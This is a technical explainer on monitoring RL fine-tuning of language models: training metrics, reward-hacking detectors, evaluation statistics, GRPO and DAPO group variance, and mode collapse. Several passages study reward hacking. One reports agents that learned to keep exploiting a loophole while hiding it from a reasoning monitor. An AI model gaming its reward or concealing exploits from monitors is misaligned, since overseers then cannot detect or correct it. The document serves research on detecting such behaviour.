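Easily computed measurements mostly show whether the optimiser is failing. They are much worse at showing when a working optimiser is training the policy towards the wrong behaviour. In the 2023 runs of Zheng and colleagues, answer length, KL divergence and perplexity (how uncertain the policy is about its own text) changed markedly when the reward and human judgments stopped agreeing. The researchers recommended watching all three to spot serious deviations, but found it hard to tell which of two similar models was better.

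### The usual dashboard

Lambert gives illustrative ranges for the first four measurements below and warns that these ranges vary with the model, task and algorithm. Lambert also gives the advice on the critic, and Verma gives the advice on the gradient norm. The last row follows from the studies of sampling and training software.

| Measurement | What it measures | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
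| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model | Gradual rise from 0 to between 2 and 5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 |
| Entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | Slow decrease | Crash to 0 |
| Answer length | Tokens per completion | Stable or slightly rising | Steady rise |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens that clipping affects | 5–30% | 0%, or above 50% |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | No sudden jumps | Spikes |
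| Critic's loss | Error in the predicted reward | Falling | Not falling |
| Probability gap | Disagreement between sampler and trainer | Small and level | Growing |

Some programs sum **KL divergence** over an answer, and others average it per token. An average of 0.01 per token is a sum of 3 for a 300-token answer and 100 for a 10,000-token answer, so a threshold from one program can be useless in another. Verma suggests a maximum of about 0.5 for runs with verifiable rewards, far below the range Lambert considers healthy.

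The divergence also shows only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, that training raises this to 90%, and that nothing else changes. The divergence per answer is

$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 1.8$$

The divergence would be the same if the answers had started to admit uncertainty instead of flattering. Even a rise in flattery from 1 in 1,000 answers to 75% gives a divergence of only 4.6, within the range Lambert considers healthy. In a real case, the legal model lost a third of its accuracy at a reported divergence of 0.007.

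Verma finds entropy the most predictive measurement. He describes it falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05 before a collapse, and recommends intervening when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. But entropy also falls when a policy becomes justifiably confident, and it can stay level while the policy deteriorates.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied such a failure in agents trained on planning, mathematics and web navigation, among other tasks. The reasoning still varied from one attempt to the next, but it had become a set of stock phrases that hardly depended on the prompt. They call this *template collapse* and explain why entropy misses it with a standard identity:

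$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Here X is the prompt plus everything that has happened so far, and Z is the reasoning. The total variety of reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of two parts. H(Z|X) is the variety among attempts at the same prompt, which entropy panels track. I(X;Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, and it can fall to zero while H(Z|X) stays high.

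To estimate the dependence, the researchers computed how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its prompt, it should be most probable under that prompt. If the reasoning is purely a template, this test finds the right prompt among 64 only 1.6% of the time. One version of the measurement had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. The new measurement predicts performance better than entropy does, but a correlation of 0.39 is still too weak to judge a single run by.

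In Zheng and colleagues' tests, **answer length** did not separate good runs from bad ones early in training. Length and perplexity changed in a similar way under every version of PPO, including the stable ones, and the researchers suspected a bias in the reward model. For training with verifiable rewards, Verma suggests tracking the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises if answers get longer without becoming more accurate.

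**Clip fraction** is zero in a correct run that makes only one update per batch, but it can also be zero because a bug makes the code use stored probabilities in place of the current ones. When Verma compressed the sampling model to 4 bits, 18.6% of token ratios fell outside a clip range of 0.2. A clip fraction of that size would look healthy, even though it came from compression rather than learning.

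**Gradient norm** can stay steady when the policy is learning nothing about the task. *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six groups by how much rewards varied among each prompt's completions. The part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with this variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was equally large in all six groups. If all completions of a prompt get the same reward, the gradient comes only from the penalty and bonus, but its norm is still not zero.

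**The critic's loss** can fall without the critic learning anything. Suppose the policy's answers become so alike that the standard deviation of their rewards drops from 1 to 0.2. The mean squared error of a critic that always predicts the average reward would then fall from 1 to 0.04. Dividing the error by the variance of the rewards removes this effect.

The average **probability gap** can hide the rare large errors of mixture-of-experts models, so the largest gap in each batch is also worth logging. Even a gap of zero would not show whether the reward is good.

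### Warnings before the reward falls

A warning is useful if it leaves time to save a checkpoint or lower the learning rate. Verma reports such a warning from a search agent that answered questions over several turns of searching and reading. In four runs with a new way of combining reward components, the number of turns per question became erratic and rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. He recommends acting when the number of turns exceeds roughly 1.5 times its usual level.

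There is little evidence for this rule. One of the four runs was unstable or crashed, another ran out of memory around step 213 without learning anything, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma also chose the threshold using the same four runs, so those runs cannot be used to test it.

Wang (2026) ran a better-designed test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. He trained agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, GRPO's scaling magnified this reward, as it may have done with Lee and colleagues' small length penalties. The agents ended up in situations that were easy to predict, with prediction accuracy near 100% and task success near zero.

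Wang set a warning rule using four collapsed runs and tested it on three others, where it gave 73, 53 and 13 steps' notice. It raised at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs, and that alarm may have been partly justified, because a later evaluation placed the run below the baseline. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 29% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 41% (both at 95% confidence).

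Both studies trained agents with rewards computed by a program. In most preference tuning, the model gives one answer per prompt, so there are no turns to count. The closest equivalent in the evidence so far is a sudden drop in answer length, which came before accuracy fell in one of Lee and colleagues' GRPO runs.

### Signs of reward hacking inside the network

Researchers have also looked for measurements that show the policy learning the wrong thing. Several use activations, which the networks compute anyway. *Energy loss*, for example, is based on the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), it rises gradually during training with a learned reward, and an excessive rise accompanies reward hacking. The paper also includes a proof that higher energy loss limits how relevant an answer can be to its prompt. Such a loss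 of relevance is close to the problem of template collapse, although template collapse is measured quite differently.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a measurement called MOP, which is taken inside the reward model. The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. If these lists are treated as points, the supervised model's answers form a cloud, and MOP measures how many of the policy's answers have become outliers. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. Tests on 15 datasets linked outliers to reward hacking, but GPT-4 rather than people judged which answers were hacked.

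Developers can also look for a direction in the policy's activations that corresponds to taking a shortcut. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models on programming problems, with and without access to a loophole, and used such a direction to score each completion. The direction found before training was almost the same afterwards, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. Developers could therefore prepare the measurement before training. But the result covers one kind of task with a known loophole, and a policy might find an exploit that this direction does not pick up.

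### Predicting reward hacking before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run started, when reward hacking would take over. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled completions hacked the reward. Models that hacked more often at the start often did not reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of completions per prompt all affected the onset, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

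Their simulator gives each training problem a probability for each of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. It learns from real runs how one batch of outcomes changes these probabilities, including for other problems. It can then simulate a new recipe many times without training a model.

The researchers fitted the simulator on ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then used it to predict the results of eight new recipes for the 4-billion-parameter version. They had trained each recipe ten times, so they could test both the simulator's prediction and an estimate from five real runs against the other five.

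| Method | Median error in onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulator did better than real runs partly because the real runs varied so much. The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, and training with the chosen orders continued 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

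The method requires a program that can recognise a hack, and the new recipe must draw on the same pool of problems. Both conditions held here because the researchers worked with programming problems and two known loopholes. In preference tuning, often no program can reliably detect the hacks that matter most, such as flattery or false confidence.

### Checks from outside the run

To find out whether the answers have improved, developers need to evaluate them with something other than the reward model used in training. The cheapest option is a second reward model, as in Anthropic's split-data test. It can score every batch but may share the first model's errors.

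A language-model judge costs more, so developers usually run it only on saved checkpoints. It compares the new policy's answers with those of an older model, and the result is a win rate. Suppose the new policy wins 55% of comparisons on 200 prompts, with no ties. The standard error and 95% confidence interval are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{200}}\approx 0.035,\qquad 0.55\pm 1.96\times 0.035\approx 0.48\ \text{to}\ 0.62$$

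The new policy may therefore be slightly worse than the old one. With an observed win rate of 55%, the interval would exclude 50% at about 380 prompts. The developer needs about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

Choosing among checkpoints adds to the problem. If ten checkpoints are all as good as the old model, and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest-scoring one will win about 55% of comparisons on 200 prompts by luck. A developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

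Testing on more prompts does not remove a judge's bias. Suppose two policies are equally good, but the new one writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The new policy's expected win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. With thousands of prompts, this would look like a clear improvement.

This kind of bias occurred in the summarisation runs with GPT-3.5 as the judge, where a difference in win rate largely disappeared when the summaries had the same length. A second reward model might not correct for it. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward model gave higher scores to notably longer answers, many with invented facts, in the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most strongly with people. Comparing answers of similar length is a simple check, although it can hide a real benefit of more detail.

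Benchmarks with known answers do not depend on a judge's taste, but their scores are also noisy. At an accuracy of about 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±16 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500.

The test procedure can matter even more than the number of questions. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting point when it always chose the most probable token, but 23.6 points lower with its thinking mode on. Benchmarks also don't measure qualities that nobody included in them. For example, OpenAI's checks did not detect sycophancy in GPT-4o.

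Human comparisons come closest to measuring what preference tuning is meant to improve, but they are slow. At five minutes each, 780 comparisons take 65 hours, so running that many for each of ten checkpoints takes 650 hours. People also disagree with each other, as the InstructGPT contractors did in about a quarter of cases, and they can favour long or flattering answers themselves.

Reading samples takes little effort and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. If 2% of answers have a certain flaw, a developer who reads 50 random answers has a 64% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 150 has a 95% chance. Reading works well for finding odd habits, broken sentences and repeated phrases. It is a poor way to estimate a small difference in quality, and a reader may not notice a false claim outside their own field.

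### Why a measurement loses value once it steers training

A measurement is informative because it usually changes with something people care about. If developers add it to the reward, training favours anything that improves the measurement, even if the answers get no better. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For example, after Wang's household agents had a prediction reward added, near-perfect prediction accuracy meant that an agent had stopped doing its task. Without that reward, accurate predictions would normally suggest that an agent understood its surroundings.

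Energy loss and MOP also become less informative when training penalises them. The researchers who proposed energy loss as a sign of reward hacking also added a penalty for it to PPO. In a run with this penalty, low energy loss shows that the penalty worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't hacking the reward in another way. The work on outliers penalises unusual answers in the same space that MOP measures, so low MOP in those runs is weak evidence too. KL divergence has always had this problem because the standard objective penalises it.

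Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a more worrying case from Baker and colleagues' work on programming agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that was given only their actions. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training signal, agents could learn to keep using an exploit without mentioning it in their reasoning, making the hacking harder to detect.

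Using a measurement only to stop a run or choose a checkpoint does less damage than training on it, because choosing among 20 checkpoints optimises for the measurement far less than thousands of gradient updates do. Repeated choices on the same prompts still favour policies that happen to suit those prompts.

Developers can reduce the problem by guiding training with one measurement and checking the result with another. *RAGEN-2* tried to prevent template collapse by selecting training prompts based on how much their rewards varied, and used the mutual-information estimate only to monitor the result. The estimate's improvement is therefore better evidence than it would have been if the policy had been trained to raise it.

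The same precaution applies to human comparisons. When developers collect them in rounds, the comparisons they use to evaluate one policy often become training data for the next reward model. To keep an independent check, they have to set aside some prompts and comparisons that they never use to train a model or choose a checkpoint.

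## Why learning needs different answers to the same prompt

Even with a perfect reward, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its completions get the same score. If eight completions all score 1, or all score 0, each score equals the mean, so every advantage in RLOO and GRPO is 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of GRPO's objective then has zero gradient, so only a KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the policy.

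When every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's formula as written divides zero by zero. Programs avoid this by setting the advantages to zero or adding a small constant to the standard deviation. Lambert lists such groups among the bugs that can spoil a run without stopping it.

A critic doesn't help when every completion of a prompt gets the same score. If that score is c, the expected gradient is c times the average of ∇log π, which is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. PPO may take some random steps until its critic has learned to predict c, but they cancel out on average.

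### Different wording and different rewards

The answers must differ in score, not only in wording. If the policy writes eight very different but wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, the checker scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing. On a yes-or-no question, the policy might answer "Yes" four times and "No" four times. One answer scores 1 and the other 0, so the policy can learn from the difference even though there are only two wordings.

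Completions still need to differ in wording, because identical completions normally get identical scores, but the gradient depends on how much their rewards vary. Razin and colleagues note in their work on reward models that the reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled completions. In the yes-or-no example, two completions differ by 1 point half the time, so the variance is 0.25. Entropy measures only the spread of the tokens, so it can be high even when the reward variance is zero.

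### The vanishing-gradient bound

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a small spread of rewards forces the gradient to be small. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound for a prompt x is

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\big\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}(r\mid x)^{2/3}$$

V is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, L is the length of the completions in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can change the network's logits. If the standard deviation is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 100 times smaller.

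Such a bound exists because the policy gradient is the average of (r − V)∇log π over the policy's completions. The softmax limits the size of ∇log π to √2·γ per token, or √2·L·γ for a completion of L tokens. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the gradient is at most this limit times the standard deviation of r. This argument gives a bound at least four times smaller than the published one.

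The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient vanishes whether the completions are all equally good or all equally bad. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Optimisers such as Adam don't help much, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and a prompt with little spread in its rewards still contributes little compared with the others. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large spread doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

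#### The experiments of 2023

The researchers looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Both models are very small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human preferences. On three of the datasets, the outputs for many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. The pretrained models often continued the text instead of doing the task, so their outputs were about equally bad.

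On two of these datasets, PPO changed a prompt's average reward more if the rewards for its answers had varied more at the start (correlations of 0.48 and 0.46). With supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

Poor sampling could also explain this result, since a policy cannot learn from a good answer that it never samples. To rule this out, one experiment used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that the exact gradient could be computed. Reinforcement learning still made almost no progress on inputs where the starting model favoured only wrong labels, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

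On NarrativeQA, one of the GRUE datasets, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses all lowered it. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. Fine-tuning with only 40% of the training steps and 1% of the labelled examples reached 96% of the reward achieved with full fine-tuning.

Preference tuning now usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, so failure on this scale is less likely. It could still happen when developers want to reverse a behavior that appears in nearly every answer.

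### Groups without signal under a pass-or-fail reward

With a pass-or-fail reward, the chance that a group gives no signal is easy to calculate. If each of G completions is correct with probability p, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is

$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) call these *silent groups* in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They also applied the formula to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using the share of 64 attempts in which Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem.

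| Chance of a correct answer | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions | 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| Average over Big-Math | 59% | 44% | 32% | 17% |

According to Bay and Yearick, 11.2% of the problems would provide no learning signal at any group size because Llama had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. The true share is probably lower. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of these problems would eventually produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

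Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. If k of G completions are correct, and we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, the average of advantage times gradient over the group is

$$\mathrm{std}\times(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}),\qquad \mathrm{std}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of log π for the correct and wrong completions. With eight completions, the standard deviation is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is. Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as "exactly the size of the training update", but this holds only if the difference between the two gradients has a length of 1. In a language model, that length varies between prompts.

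### Near-ties under a learned reward

Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly, but near-ties are much more likely, especially when a prompt has many equally good answers. GRPO scales up the small differences between these scores, so the resulting advantages are as large as those from large differences.

Suppose four completions score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00. The mean is 2.00 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would give the same advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best completion to the worst 88% of the time when the gap is 2 points, but only 50.5% of the time when it is 0.02. GRPO still gives the completions the same weights in both cases. Programs add a constant to the standard deviation, but it is too small to prevent this (0.0001 in Lambert's code).

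Random errors in the scores partly cancel out over many prompts, but systematic errors do not. If the reward model gives longer answers slightly higher scores and a prompt's completions are otherwise equally good, length determines which completions get a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores then gives this small bias the same weight as a real difference in quality.

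This problem is far smaller with pass-or-fail rewards. When some of a group of eight answers pass and others fail, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages at most threefold. In the example with learned scores, the division enlarges them 141-fold. Experiments with verifiable rewards are therefore weak evidence of how harmful the division is in preference tuning.

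### More completions or a higher temperature

The most direct way to make a group more likely to be mixed is to sample more completions per prompt, but the same total number of completions then covers fewer prompts. On Big-Math, 512 completions are enough to try 64 problems eight times each, and about 36 of those groups would be mixed. With 16 completions per problem, they cover only 32 problems and yield about 22 mixed groups. The larger groups do give a more accurate comparison and are more likely to include a rare correct answer.

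The best group size depends on how hard the problem is. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 completions to reach 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69. Giving every prompt the same number of completions is therefore wasteful. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) distributes them unevenly, based on the finding that the gradient is largest when the rewards vary most.

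*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) reduces the number of completions by sampling in stages and stopping once a completion is correct. If every attempt fails, the method replaces one with an old correct answer to the same prompt, when one is available. This gives the group for a hard problem both correct and incorrect answers, but the policy then trains on an answer it might no longer generate. The method doesn't help with problems so easy that every attempt succeeds.

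Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied without requiring extra completions. If the policy chooses a right answer with probability 90% and a wrong one with 10%, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 changes these to 81% and 19%. The chance that all eight completions in a group give the same answer, and so provide no learning signal, falls from 43% to 19%. Doubling the number of completions at the original temperature would have about the same effect.

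In long answers, however, the added randomness affects every token. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of an error that ruins the answer, 90% of answers are free of such errors, compared with 37% at 0.1% per token. On NarrativeQA, higher temperatures reduced the final reward, probably because nearly all of the additional answers were bad too.

Neither remedy deals with near-ties. If a prompt has many equally good answers, sampling 64 of them instead of four still leaves only small differences in score.

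### Discarding silent groups

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DAPO* that groups with only correct answers became more common as training went on, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. Their fix, *dynamic sampling*, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full.

They tested it as the last of five changes to GRPO. The policy started from Qwen2.5-32B and trained without a KL penalty on about 17,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each batch had 512 prompts, with 16 completions per prompt. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

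| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Raise the upper clip limit from 0.20 to 0.28 | 38 |
| + Penalise answers increasingly as they near the length limit | 41 |
| + Average the loss over all tokens | 42 |
| + Discard silent groups | 50 |

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, 8 points, but the table doesn't show what it would achieve alone because the changes were added one after another, in a single order. Each configuration also has only one reported score, and 8 points on AIME 2024 correspond to only 2.4 problems. Repeating each test 32 times reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the variation between training runs.

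The cost depends on difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many completions it takes on average to get at least one right and one wrong answer to a prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

This number is 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%. The paper also warns that reported training steps usually count only updates, while there can be several times as many sampling steps. *DAPO* claims that total training time hardly changes, because the longest answers determine how long sampling takes and the policy needs fewer updates.

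Later results are less favourable. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of GRPO's groups had no spread. Switching to DAPO's resampling took 1.87 times as many completions but only about 40% more time per epoch, which partly supports the claim that training time grows more slowly than the number of completions. Two measures of correlation rose by only 0.006 and 0.008. The final system uses plain GRPO because the researchers could not spare the extra training time.

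*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with eight completions per prompt, dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare. This explanation doesn't fit DAPO as published, which keeps or discards all of a prompt's completions together.

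*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection. It proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling increases the size of the expected advantage far more for wrong answers than for right ones, and concludes that the policy mainly learns to avoid its observed mistakes. With eight completions and a success rate of 5%, filtering makes the average push against a wrong answer about 3.3 times as strong. But the average rises only because the filter removes groups in which wrong answers had an advantage of zero. The advantages within each remaining group don't change and still add up to zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show that filtering shifts learning towards avoiding mistakes.

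In preference tuning, a filter for exact ties would discard almost nothing. Developers would instead have to set a minimum spread, and the right value would depend on the reward model's scale and accuracy.

### Choosing prompts of medium difficulty

Developers can generate fewer groups that they have to discard by predicting which prompts will produce both correct and incorrect answers. The simplest method is to test the starting model on every problem and keep those of medium difficulty. Qi and colleagues did this in their FP16 study, using only problems with success rates between 20% and 80%. With eight completions per problem, even problems at the edge of this range have only a 17% chance that all eight will be correct or all eight will be incorrect.

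These success rates become outdated as the policy improves, so newer methods update them during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether that prompt is worth sampling. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects prompts before generating completions, but deliberately includes some whose usefulness is uncertain.

The main drawback of selecting prompts is that it can exclude the hardest problems, which may be the ones developers most want the policy to solve. RL-ZVP, another method described in *EP-GRPO*, keeps groups whose answers all receive the same reward and bases their tokens' advantages on entropy. The policy can then learn from every prompt, but differences in reward no longer determine how strongly each token changes.

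With a learned reward, developers can select prompts by how widely the scores of their answers vary instead of by success rate. A wide spread may come from real differences in quality or from errors in the reward model, so some of the selected prompts are worth checking by hand.

### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the near-tie example, the advantages become +0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0, so the prompt has almost no effect on the policy. RLOO's advantages are the same apart from a constant factor.

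Removing the division also changes how much the policy learns from each problem. With very large groups, GRPO weights a given small improvement in success rate 2.3 times as heavily on a problem solved 5% or 95% of the time as on one solved half the time. Dr. GRPO weights both equally. For Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

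Hard problems may therefore improve more slowly without the division. After 150 steps in the same simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But the simulation involved no language model, and each problem had its own parameter, so learning to solve one problem could not help with another.

Dropping the division by each group's standard deviation doesn't help when all the answers in a group get the same score, and it makes the size of the updates depend on the scale of the reward model's scores again. Whitening the advantages over the whole batch corrects the scale without separately enlarging the small differences within each nearly tied group. For learned rewards, whitening over the batch seems the better choice, although this argument is based on arithmetic, not on a direct comparison in preference tuning.

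### Distinct answers in the comparison data

The reward model also needs varied answers. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, train theirs with the usual loss, whose gradient for one comparison is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

If the two completions are identical, the terms in the second bracket cancel and the reward model learns nothing.

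If the answers differ but are about equally good, annotators who have to choose one will produce nearly random labels. If they chose the first answer 52% of the time, it would take about 2,400 judgments for that result to differ significantly from an even split (at the 95% level), compared with about 15 if they chose it 75% of the time.

Pairs of almost equally good answers can still be useful, since enough conflicting labels teach the reward model to give similar scores to similar answers. But a dataset usually contains only one judgment for each pair, and the label doesn't show whether the choice was close. The loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises above the loser's, so the reward model can learn accidental features of the winner. If annotators pick the longer or more confident answer when the choice is close, the reward model can learn to favor those answers too. Developers can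 reduce these problems by letting annotators mark ties or record how strong their preference is.

Developers can collect more distinct answers by sampling from several models or at a higher temperature. But the reward model may then learn to recognise large differences and not the smaller ones among the policy's own completions.

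## How training removes the variety it needs

Training tends to make a policy's completions more alike, so it uses up the differences from which the policy learns. Researchers apply the word "collapse" to several kinds of lost variety, which don't always occur together:

| Kind | What becomes narrow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Next-token probabilities, over the course of one run | One token has almost all the probability at nearly every position |
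| Low variety per prompt | Answers to the same prompt | Eight requests for a joke produce the same joke |
| Sameness across prompts | Answers to different prompts | Every answer opens with praise and ends with a list |
| Sameness across models | Answers from separately developed models | Several companies' models suggest the same title for a story |

A policy that chooses freely among synonyms can have high entropy and still give the same advice every time. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures variety in tokens separately from variety in whole outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

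### What the optimum looks like

The standard objective favours narrow output even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. The optimal policy produces the better one exp(0.1/β) times as often as the other:

| KL coefficient β | Better answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
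| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy turns this slight preference into a 7 to 1 ratio between the answers' probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the ratio exceeds 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, a common value in training with verifiable rewards.

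*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in the strict sense that no such probability reaches zero. At β = 0.01, the second answer in the example would appear about once in 22,000 samples.

Answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a correct method 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer. To become equally likely, it would need a reward higher by β log 15, or about 0.14 at β = 0.05.

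Human comparisons may tip such ties towards the more common answer. People can prefer text because it sounds familiar, a tendency that *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls *typicality bias*. If the reward model learns to add α log π_ref to an answer's true quality, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

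With α and β both at 0.05, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was 10 times as common as an equally good one becomes 100 times as common. If β is 0.01 instead, it becomes a million times as common. The formula assumes a simple form of bias, and α will differ between groups of annotators, but it shows that a slight preference for familiar text can have a large effect.

### How updates favour common answers

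Training can narrow the output further than the optimum requires, because the algorithm reinforces only the answers it samples. Suppose a softmax policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and only A and B are correct. If training follows the average policy gradient without a KL penalty, A's logit at first rises five times as fast as B's, because A appears five times as often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is at 96% and B at 3%. The ratio of A to B has grown from 5 to 33, although both received the same reward throughout.

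Chance adds to this effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both numbers and 0 for anything else. Across several KL coefficients and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but some settled on 2. The optimum keeps the starting ratio, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, which were probably caused by chance differences in early sampling.

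*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight randomly generated base models. In every case, nearly all outputs became valid while entropy fell towards zero. The policies were tiny models in which each token depended only on the one before it, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a language model would collapse.

#### Why entropy falls

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out how one GRPO update changes the entropy H of a next-token distribution. If the sampled token has probability p and advantage Â, the rate of change per unit of step size η is

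$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\hat A\,\Phi(p),\qquad \Phi(p)=p\,(\log p+H)-\sum_v \pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H)$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and whichever token is reinforced has an advantage of 1. Reinforcing the 70% token lowers the entropy at a rate of 0.15. Reinforcing the 20% token raises it at a rate of 0.36, and reinforcing either 5% token raises it at a rate of 0.32.

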